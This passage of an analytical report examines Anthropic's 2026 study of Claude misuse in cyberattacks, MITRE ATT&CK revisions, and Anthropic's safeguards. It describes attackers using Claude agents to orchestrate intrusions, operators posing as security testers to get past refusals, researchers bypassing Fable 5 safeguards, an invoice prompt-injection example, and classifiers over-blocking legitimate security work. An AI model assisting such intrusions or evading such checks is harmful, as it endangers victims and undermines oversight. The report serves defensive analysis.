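Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, nearly twice as many as the median account, across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, so ranking accounts by number of techniques would not have put GTG-1002 at the top. This fits the study's overall finding that the number of techniques was only weakly linked to the risk score.

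The comparison may not be quite fair, because the group used many accounts and the study's other figures are per account. Guru and colleagues do not say whether the 30 techniques came from one account or from all of them. If they combined the accounts, each account would have shown at most 30 techniques and probably looked even more ordinary.

Guru and colleagues name three differences between this group and attackers with similar technique counts. First, Claude carried out the work within a stage instead of suggesting what a person should do. During reconnaissance, it ran the searches and chose what to look at next without waiting for an operator.

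After getting into one victim's systems, Claude collected passwords and other secrets and used them to reach more of that victim's cloud environment. In a typical case from the June study, a user might ask Claude for a program that collects passwords, then run it and decide what to do with the results. GTG-1002 left many of those steps to Claude, subject to an operator's approval.

The third difference is that people set the strategy while Claude handled the details and adapted to unexpected systems. Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download. Anthropic gave a slightly different impression in its November post, where it wrote that data left the victims' networks "with minimal human supervision". The two accounts may describe different victims, or a person may have ordered the download and left the rest to Claude.

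### Will scaffolding be a lasting sign of danger?

Guru and colleagues argue from this case that using AI for work inside a network marks out high-risk attackers now, but that this sign will become less useful as more attackers do it. They argue that scaffolding that links the stages of an attack with little human input will still set the most dangerous attackers apart. In its shorter post on the study, Anthropic calls scaffolding "the more durable differentiator".

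Scaffolding could let a small group attempt far more break-ins than before, even with frequent errors. A person who has to copy each answer from a chat window into a victim's network can attack only a limited number of organisations at once. GTG-1002's framework let a few people pursue many targets in parallel and intervene mainly to review results and make decisions.

It is unclear whether scaffolding is the best way to tell attackers apart, because GTG-1002 is the only case Guru and colleagues work through. They do not report how many other accounts had their own scaffolding or how those accounts scored. If ten low-risk users had built similar frameworks and achieved nothing with them, the published figures would not show it.

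The group's score of 100 is not independent evidence either. Guru and colleagues attribute it to the group's use of AI agents, but a score of 100 requires the maximum for intent, technical skill and impact as well as for how much Claude could help. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies with Claude only as an adviser would also get many of those points.

No part of the formula specifically measures orchestration. The closest part is the extra credit for the interface, which most of the other accounts would also have received for using Claude Code. Orchestration could still have raised the score indirectly by increasing Claude's contribution and the resulting harm. Guru and colleagues do not separate these effects.

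The group's techniques were more remarkable than their number suggests. They included logging in to other computers remotely and packing up data before taking it, two of the five techniques that stood out among the highest-risk accounts. Checking only for remote logins would have narrowed the study's 832 accounts to fewer than a dozen, including GTG-1002 if the group is among the 832. The case is good evidence against judging attackers by how many techniques they use, but much weaker evidence against judging them by which techniques they use.

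Klein's description of the framework also complicates Anthropic's claim that an attacker's skill has become a poor guide to how dangerous they are. If building the framework was the hardest part of the operation, it was a sign of skilled people with time and money.

That may already be changing. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that publicly available software reproduces much of the same scaffolding, and that the way GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This supports Anthropic's prediction that such attacks would become more common, but it undermines the idea that scaffolding will remain a way to tell attackers apart. If beginners can download it, investigators will learn as little about attackers from its presence as they do now from the use of Claude Code. Attackers could become more dangerous overall without it becoming any easier for investigators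 to decide which to stop first.

Anthropic could test the idea by grading the accounts it has already studied on how many attack stages their software linked together and how often a person had to step in. It could then check whether those grades predicted confirmed break-ins better than lateral movement did. The existing ATT&CK labels are not enough for this because none of them covers orchestration.

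## What the ATT&CK catalogue leaves out, and how MITRE has revised it

Anthropic's criticism of ATT&CK is narrower than it may sound. Guru and colleagues had an existing category for each of their 13,873 observations. They argue that the catalogue has no ID numbers for three kinds of behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart:

- an AI agent linking the stages of an attack on its own
- an AI deciding in real time where to go next inside a network
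- an AI carrying out actions with no human intervention

Further on, they add a fourth, the autonomous selection of targets.

The study cannot show how common actions missing from ATT&CK are, because Anthropic recorded only actions that matched an ATT&CK entry. The evidence for them comes mainly from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. People picked the targets and approved the major steps, so the campaign does not show an AI choosing its own victims or working without human intervention.

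### Why orchestration is hard to fit in

Suppose the furniture gang wants to know which user accounts exist on the company's network. A gang member could run the search himself, or an AI agent could decide the list would be useful and fetch it. The company's computers would record much the same search either way, and an analyst would label both "account discovery", because the label describes what happened to the network, not who or what decided to do it.

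The labels also give little information about how one step led to the next. If the gang then finds a password and uses it to reach another machine, the analyst adds labels for credential access and lateral movement. The three labels would be the same whether a person spent a week on the work or an agent finished it in ten minutes.

MITRE could not easily fix this by adding orchestration as another technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal, and orchestration can serve any goal, so it would belong under almost every tactic. MITRE does list some techniques more than once. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's online study guide to version 20, shows the use of valid accounts under at least four tactics. But an analyst would learn very little about any tactic from an entry that appeared under all 15.

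Guru and colleagues therefore propose "cross-cutting categories" for the autonomous and decision-making behaviour that chains several techniques. An analyst could keep the three labels for the furniture gang's actions and add a fourth to show that an agent had linked the actions. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could change.

Guru and colleagues propose new categories but do not name or define them, and the definitions would be difficult to write. A category limited to attacks without human intervention would exclude GTG-1002, the campaign Anthropic uses to argue for the change. If a category covered any attack in which an agent took two steps in a row, it might soon apply to most attacks.

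### Should MITRE add it?

The best reason to add such a category is that analysts lose important information when they share only technique labels. On those labels alone, GTG-1002 looked much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. With a common label for orchestration, companies could count such attacks and see whether they were becoming more frequent, which nobody can do from the June study. Defenders might also respond differently, because an alert that somebody reads the next morning is of little use if an agent can get from the bookkeeper's computer to the customer records in minutes.

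The case against rests on ATT&CK's purpose. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes MITRE's approach as focusing on behaviour rather than on specific tools. On this view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions. The furniture maker needs to notice an intruder listing its user accounts, whether the intruder is a person or a program.

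Anthropic could see Claude making decisions, but an investigator at the furniture maker would usually have to guess from the speed and pattern of the activity whether an AI was making them, so two investigators could easily label the same intrusion differently.

This is a good reason to define the category carefully, but it does not rule the category out, because MITRE already lists behaviour that victims rarely see. *Query Public AI Services* (2026), MITRE's entry for attackers who research their targets with a chatbot, states that much of this activity happens outside the target organisation's view.

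MITRE also has to weigh stability. *The Classification That Was Promised*, Verik Editorial's commentary on the June study, points out that companies build detection rules and other tools around ATT&CK's numbers, and that these tools break if a number's meaning changes. It also accepts that the catalogue must be current enough to describe what defenders are seeing. A category designed around the coding agents of 2025, however, could become outdated.

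MITRE could instead record orchestration in its campaign entries. These suit it better than technique entries because each describes a particular operation, and orchestration is a feature of the whole operation. The information is currently in the written description, so readers cannot easily count or filter campaigns by it. MITRE could add a standard field showing whether people chose each action, approved each stage or only set the goal, without changing the technique numbers.

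That seems the better first step, though it would not give Anthropic everything it wants. The main part of ATT&CK version 20 had only 57 campaigns, and most companies' incidents are never added as campaigns. To compare ordinary attacks, analysts would still need to use the same field in their own records.

### ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems

MITRE's separate catalogue, ATLAS, mainly covers attacks on AI systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, has been expanding it and developing exercises that let defenders rehearse such attacks. The first exercises included attacks on organisations' chatbots.

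Suppose the furniture maker has an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices. The gang could hide instructions in an invoice, hoping the assistant will follow them and send out customer records. This is indirect prompt injection, which MITRE covers in the ATLAS entry *Indirect*. The entry describes an attacker placing instructions in material that a model takes in from another source, such as a website or a database. In this example the gang attacks the victim's AI, whereas in Anthropic's study the attackers used AI themselves, and a victim might have had no AI system.

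So ATLAS is not an obvious place for the behaviour Anthropic wants to record, although the two catalogues overlap. Another ATLAS entry, *Generate Malicious Commands*, covers attackers who have a model write commands during an operation. MITRE says this may help them adapt more quickly to different environments, and gives a campaign by the Russian group APT28 as an example. This comes close to the real-time decisions Anthropic describes, but a model can write a command without deciding what the attack should do next. Guru and colleagues do not discuss ATLAS.

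MITRE also links the two catalogues directly. For example, the reconnaissance tactic in the ATLAS data file refers to its counterpart in ATT&CK. An analyst could therefore use both to describe an attack in which someone used one AI model against another, but would still have no label for an agent that linked the whole operation.

### Version 19 came out before the study

Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK, which MITRE replaced with version 19 on 28 April 2026, 36 days before Guru and colleagues published the study. Most of the important changes in version 18 concerned MITRE's advice on detecting attacks. Version 19 changed the list of tactics and added several entries that mention AI.

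The table includes the main AI-related techniques in version 19 and the prompt-injection techniques that followed in version 20.

| Technique | Version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | Using a public AI service to research people or organisations to target |
| Generate Content | 19 | Producing text, images, audio or video for use in an operation, with or without AI |
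| Social Engineering | 19 | Persuading people to grant access, reveal information or approve a request, sometimes with AI-enabled voice calls |
| Direct Prompt Injection | 20 | Giving an AI system harmful instructions directly |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 20 | Placing harmful instructions in material that an AI system reads |

The three version 19 definitions, listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, cover only a small part of what the banned users did with Claude. If the furniture gang asked Claude who kept the company's books, that would count as querying a public AI service. Having Claude write the false invoice would count as generating content, but so would writing it by hand, so an analyst who saw only the label "Generate Content" could not tell whether the gang had used AI.

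Querying a public AI service is different because the technique depends on the tool. MITRE cites research by Google and Microsoft and gives two examples, APT42 and Kimsuky, both of which used language models to find people or organisations to target. SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* emphasises that MITRE adds techniques when attackers have used them in real operations, so AI-assisted research had evidently met that requirement.

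An older entry, called Artificial Intelligence, covers attackers who obtain AI tools during the preparation stage of an attack. The version reproduced by Glexia, a security company, also mentions attackers using a public model to outsource or automate tasks, which sounds closer to orchestration. Because the entry is limited to preparation, it can be used to record that the gang got access to Claude, but not that Claude later ran most of the break-in.

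Version 19 also added the campaign entry for GTG-1002, which describes agents carrying out the operation with little human involvement. So MITRE had recorded orchestration before Guru and colleagues published their criticism, but had not given it a technique number. None of the three new techniques requires an agent to link several actions. Hermes Codex, a security blog, describes version 19 as "formalizing agentic threats", which is true of the campaign entry but not of those techniques.

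The campaign description also shows a weakness of recording orchestration in prose. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, MITRE writes that the group used Claude Code for activities from reconnaissance to exfiltration "at approximately 30 entities". A reader could conclude that the group stole data from all 30, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

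### Version 20 and the Mexican breach

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026 and said it included "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", presumably meaning attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The two prompt-injection techniques clearly belong to the first group, and they bring part of ATLAS's subject into ATT&CK.

Rees also lists a new technique called Anti-Automation Evasion, with two sub-techniques, under the tactic that covers hiding. Its name suggests it covers getting past checks meant to block automated activity. If so, it might apply to some of the banned users who wanted to manage many accounts by program or stop websites from recognising a browser. But it would describe only one kind of evasion and wouldn't cover an agent that runs an attack from one stage to the next.

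The new version also includes a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The security company Gambit investigated the breach and published its full report on 10 April 2026. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit found that a single attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker broke into nine government organisations and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records.

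An earlier report from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*, puts the number of victims at ten or more, including a financial institution. This may differ from Gambit's count of nine only because Gambit's are all government bodies. ThaiCERT also says the attackers sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts to analyse weaknesses, write attack programs and produce reports. They used GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data.

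This was a serious case of AI use inside networks, but less clearly one of orchestration. A thousand prompts over about seven weeks is roughly 20 a day, which one person could easily type, although Claude Code can carry out many actions after a single prompt. Unit 42, which has investigated later activity connected with the breach, says the reports on these operations describe attackers using several models to troubleshoot problems. That sounds more like a person repeatedly asking for help than an agent running the operation. However, Gambit found that the attacker used AI to execute commands as well as plan.

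MITRE calls the Mexican operation "AI-assisted" and GTG-1002's "AI-orchestrated". Each term also appears in the title of the report that described the case, Gambit's for the first and Anthropic's for the second, so the two terms are probably not levels on a scale. MITRE would have to define them before a reader could use them to compare campaigns.

Neither the techniques in the table nor Anti-Automation Evasion meets Anthropic's request. The campaign entries meet part of it by describing how attackers used AI across an operation. MITRE announced no cross-cutting category in its release notes for version 20, and the main catalogue still has the same 15 tactics as version 19. A new technique for one kind of autonomous behaviour would have to be listed under one or more of those tactics, so it would not be the separate kind of category that Guru and colleagues proposed.

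MITRE's release notes for versions 19 and 20 do not credit the June study. Version 19 came out five weeks before the study, though the GTG-1002 entry cites Anthropic's earlier reports. The version 20 notes thank 12 contributors and do not identify any of them with Anthropic. The talks between the two organisations may still have influenced MITRE, but the notes contain no evidence of this.

### Defense evasion no longer exists as a single tactic

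In version 19, MITRE split the defense evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding from security tools, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or weakening them. This is the most important change for readers of the study, though it is unrelated to AI. In the furniture case, disguising the harmful program is now Stealth, and switching off the security software on the bookkeeper's computer is Defense Impairment.

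The study found that 84.4% of accounts used Claude for defense evasion, but this figure doesn't correspond to any single tactic in the current catalogue because its largest components now belong to different tactics.

| What users wanted | Share of accounts | Tactic since version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing files or code | 64.7% | Stealth |
| Process injection | 30.3% | Stealth, and still privilege escalation |
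| Impairing defenses | About 55% | Defense Impairment |

Based on the published figures, if Anthropic relabelled the same actions, at least 64.7% of accounts would fall under Stealth and at least about 55% under Defense Impairment. Ignoring any actions that fit only newly added techniques, the two categories together could cover at most 84.4% of accounts. Their minimum shares add up to almost 120%, so at least 35% of accounts, or about 290, must have used Claude for both purposes. Adding the new shares together would count those accounts twice.

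Defense evasion might also lose its place as the most common tactic. 69% of accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, so at least that share falls under resource development. If the share for Stealth were close to its minimum, resource development would rank first. The headline finding would then change without any change in what the users did.

Anthropic could convert many of the labels automatically. MITRE has published guidance on moving to the new tactics, and it replaced the old technique for impairing defenses with more specific ones. But for some labels, an analyst would have to check what the user was trying to do, because MITRE now has separate techniques for exploiting a software flaw to stay hidden and exploiting one to weaken defenses.

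SCYTHE lists Stealth as TA0005, which was previously the number for defense evasion. A program that compared old and new data by tactic number alone would therefore treat every old case of defense evasion as Stealth, including cases where somebody disabled security software. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how the company's customers can find and relabel the affected rules in its security software.

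The new techniques could also raise the median number of techniques per account if one request received an extra label, such as Generate Content. They could distort Verizon's measure of rarity, which counted the known malicious programs that use each technique, because a newly added technique may have few programs listed even if attackers use it every day. Researchers comparing the June study with a later one would therefore need to classify both sets of summaries with the same version of ATT&CK before concluding that attackers have changed.

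## What Anthropic changed in its safeguards

Guru and colleagues say Anthropic tuned its detection to the techniques associated with high risk scores and began automatically blocking some requests. The company also set up an approval process for security professionals whose work resembles an attack.

It is hard to tell how much of this followed from the study. Anthropic's only comment in its news post is that the findings "helped inform" its safeguards. According to AppSec Santa (2026), the blocking began with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nearly seven weeks before the study came out. Early results could still have influenced the design, because Anthropic was probably analysing most of the data by then for Verizon's May report.

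### Detecting risky accounts

Anthropic uses two kinds of automatic detector, classifiers and probes. Classifiers, the AI systems that helped to find the banned accounts, check what users ask Claude and what it answers. Probes examine Claude's internal calculations, the long series of numbers it computes as it produces a response. Researchers can train a probe to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany, for example, writing malware.

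Guru and colleagues say Anthropic expanded both to cover techniques associated with high scores. These techniques include remote logins and extracting stored passwords, so the new detectors should help investigators find attackers inside a victim's network, but they may also flag system administrators. Guru and colleagues describe the expansion as finished in one passage and under way in another.

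Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people ask Claude for help with remote logins and 100 of them are attackers. A detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and 999 innocent users. Anthropic would need more evidence before banning anybody.

Anthropic was also developing signals for the multistep, autonomous behaviour that ATT&CK does not cover. Listing a company's user accounts, testing a password or opening a folder of customer records may each look harmless, but an agent that does all three in a few minutes looks more suspicious. However, ordinary users also leave Claude Code to work through long tasks on its own, so autonomy alone is a poor sign of an attack. Guru and colleagues do not report how well the new signals work.

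### Blocking individual requests

A ban usually comes after an attacker has had some help, which blocking individual requests can prevent. If the furniture gang asks for a program to lock the company's files for ransom, a classifier can stop Claude from answering, whether or not Anthropic later closes the account. Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and mass data theft as examples of what Anthropic now blocks on its most capable models.

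In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories it used for Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model that it had released the month before.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware, hiding from security software, copying out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, lateral movement, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
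| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading security logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited category covers the most common uses in the June study, including malware development. Lateral movement, the study's strongest marker of high risk, is in a less restricted category because legitimate security testers do it too. These classifiers don't cover getting past checks against automated activity, so they might not stop the banned users who wanted to prevent websites from recognising a browser. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities they don't cover.

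Anthropic also knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin stops more attacks but also more legitimate work.

### When a defender makes the same request

Suppose the furniture maker hires a tester to find out whether somebody who controlled the bookkeeper's computer could reach the customer records. The tester asks Claude to list the user accounts on the network and look for a route to the machine that holds those records. The gang could make exactly the same request, and Claude cannot see that only the tester has the company's permission.

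Asking users about their purpose does not solve this dual-use problem, because attackers can lie. For example, the operators behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign told Claude they were security testers.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program checks users outside the conversation. Security professionals apply, and Anthropic relaxes some of its blocking for them after verifying who they are and what they do. In mid-2026 the program was free and covered the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic. In October Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers and included Mythos, its most capable line of models for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules.

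| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

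No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Applicants for Red Team Access must also confirm that they run background checks and, in most cases, show evidence of their testers' qualifications or past work.

A verified account would be especially valuable to a thief, so Anthropic requires extra login protection and, for now, makes members replace their access keys at least every seven days. It also normally keeps members' data so that it can check for misuse. Anthropic reported in September that one hacktivist had run a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

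The rules exclude some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, even if they do the same work as a company's testing team. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic may refuse organisations whose identity it cannot confirm, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

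### Complaints from security researchers

Complaints began in early April, before the release of Opus 4.7. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April that Claude Code had started blocking security research that it had allowed days before. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time.

AppSec Santa describes a defender whom Claude Code blocked when he or she tried to understand a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton also describes a block, but Anthropic approved his application to the verification program within a few days. The approval did not cover writing ransomware.

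Fable 5 drew similar complaints in June. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said this had happened with routine work investigating and responding to break-ins. If his experience was typical, the classifiers were reacting more to the subject of cybersecurity than to signs of an attack.

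Anthropic did not dispute that the blocking was too broad. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's Dianne Penn as saying that some benign requests might "end up being blocked initially". Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged that many users had complained and presented this as evidence that the safeguards were strong. Complaints from legitimate users do show that the safeguards are strict, but they don't show whether the safeguards stop attackers.

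Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. The rate for security professionals could be much higher, because most people use Claude for other things. If 2% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and relaxed some of the restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says anyone can now use the model to look for flaws in source code, and that its classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. The classifiers are still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without the original number, it is unclear how much blocking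 remains. Anthropic warns in its October rules that even verified professionals may find permitted work blocked.

### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

The June study covered generally available models, not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic handled through a separate program called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported the program's launch on 7 April in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The program let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. On 2 June, the day before the study came out, Anthropic added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

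Guru and colleagues say Glasswing lets Anthropic study what its strongest model can do in an attack and design safeguards before the wider public gets access. Glasswing began after the period covered by the study's data, so the 832 accounts cannot show how attackers would use Mythos or whether restricting it reduced misuse.

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, CyberScoop reported that the company would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic widened access by releasing Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had been improving these safeguards for months and, in the month before launch, had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

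Fable 5's classifiers cover reconnaissance, discovery and lateral movement as well as the exploitation of flaws. This fits the study's emphasis on work inside a network, but in its launch post Anthropic attributes the broad coverage to the hacking abilities of Mythos-class models, not to the study. Anthropic also began keeping data from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. GTG-1002 split up its attack in this way, and a classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss such an attack.

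On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws the researchers had found with Fable 5, so in this case the stricter blocking kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

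### Has misuse fallen?

Anthropic has not published a measurement showing that these changes reduced misuse. Its tests before Fable 5's release measured how well the safeguards resisted misuse. In one set of tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a method that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that misusing Fable 5 is difficult, but they do not show what attackers did when it refused.

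In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, though attackers continued to misuse its other models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 had been public for only about nine weeks by the end of August, when the report's cases end, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

A better test would compare similar accounts before and after the blocking began in April 2026. The June study could supply the earlier figures, because its data end in March. Anthropic would need to report how often people asked for help with an attack, how often they got it and how many came back after a ban. A fall in the number of malicious accounts alone would not be enough, since attackers might have moved to another company's model.

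Banning an account interrupts an operation, and the account's records can help investigators warn victims, as they did in the espionage case. But an attacker can open another account, and banning an account whose keys were stolen also cuts off the customer who owns it. Providers also cannot ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

These alternatives are improving. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model, with better software around it, to reproduce the few cybersecurity abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify.

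The effect of a ban or block therefore depends on what the attacker can use instead. If the furniture gang wants a familiar kind of malware, many other models may be good enough, and losing Claude might delay it by only a few days. An attacker who needs a flaw that only the strongest models can find has fewer alternatives. Anthropic's safeguards are likely to matter more against that attacker than against most of the 832 accounts in the study, whose owners mainly wanted help with techniques that were already common.

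## Whether later cases and other investigators bear out the findings

The June study describes what one company, Anthropic, saw in its users' accounts. By December 2026, readers could compare it with Anthropic's September report on misuse and with several reports by firms that investigate computer break-ins.

The cases in Anthropic's report run from December 2025 to August 2026, so the first four months overlap with the study, and some of the attackers may be among the 832 accounts. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, not typical, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report has no overall figures on misuse. It does include indicators of compromise, which researchers had wanted but not found in the account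 of GTG-1002.

The investigators, who include Unit 42, CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant, all work for companies that sell security products or services. Many of their recent cases involve "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolding that lets an AI agent carry out much of an attack from a general instruction. Developers wrote many of these frameworks for authorised security testing. The one that drew the most attention, ARTEX, came out in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using it by August.

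### AI agents at work inside networks

Only 54 accounts in the June study used Claude for lateral movement, and the shift towards work inside networks during the year was slight. The later cases contain much more of this work.

Unit 42 tracked more than 10 campaigns between July and September 2026 in which attackers broke in through a flawed web application and then handed the attack to an AI agent. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands. The agent explored the first machine, then mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. Most users in the June study instead asked Claude for help with preparation.

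*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate case, in which an attacker used AI agents to breach a company's network within hours. OffSeq's summary of the investigation, which has the same title, gives the time as under 10 hours. The agents collected passwords, gained more rights on the network and took over the victim's own AI services. The attack involved more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, compared with 30 for GTG-1002 and a median of 16 in the June study. The comparison is only rough, because Unit 42 labelled traces of a completed break-in, while Anthropic labelled summaries of what users did with Claude.

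Two of Anthropic's September cases also involve a lot of work inside networks:

- A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Under the operators' direction, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved between machines. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.
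- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

These cases show that attackers use AI deep inside real networks, which the labels in the June study could not establish. They don't show how common this is. Unit 42 chose its campaigns because an agent had run them, so they were certain to involve AI inside the victims' networks. Anthropic's data have the opposite bias because they include people preparing attacks that may never happen. Unit 42's findings therefore don't conflict with the June study's figure of 6.5% of accounts using Claude for lateral movement.

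The later evidence fits less well with the idea in Anthropic's news post that attackers are shifting from using AI to get into systems towards using it once inside. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold. Attackers are probably using AI more both to get in and once they are inside. The study could still have been right about its own period, since its data end four months before ARTEX appeared.

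### Can less skilled people now do advanced work?

In September, Anthropic argued that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out advanced attacks. Its best example is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone, attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations and used Claude to build a service that let visitors search tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data by name for people linked to a political movement.

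The hacktivist did the work of a team alone, but was not necessarily unskilled, and also built custom tools for the campaign. Anthropic's other examples don't clearly involve unskilled attackers either. Two members of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates were not beginners.

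More direct evidence comes from CrowdStrike, which in October described four attackers who used AI agents, two with sophisticated software around the model and two with simple software. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the two with simple software still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such campaigns on a larger scale is the budget for tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, rather than the difficulty of the engineering.

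In one intrusion that CrowdStrike described later that month, the attackers' agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone, according to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). At hypothetical prices of $0.20 and $5 per million tokens, that would cost $280 and $7,000 respectively. Attackers who steal access to a model, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, can leave the victim to pay.

CrowdStrike's two simple cases show that an attacker doesn't need to build anything like GTG-1002's framework, which Klein called the hardest part of that operation. The attackers may still have been skilled, because an expert may also choose simple software if it is good enough.

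The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. In September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Both claims are plausible, but the FBI is describing what the software makes possible, and Google is describing attackers' resources rather than their skill. To show that beginners are behind serious break-ins, investigators would need evidence about the attackers, such as their earlier work or the instructions they gave their agents.

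The later cases strongly support the claim that a few people can now do what used to take a team. They support the claim about skill less well, and they can't be used to test the June study's weak correlation between skill and risk, because none of these investigators graded attackers' skill in a comparable way. CrowdStrike presents part of the claim about skill as a forecast, expecting low-skilled attackers to become much more dangerous in the 12 months to October 2027.

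### Orchestration has become common

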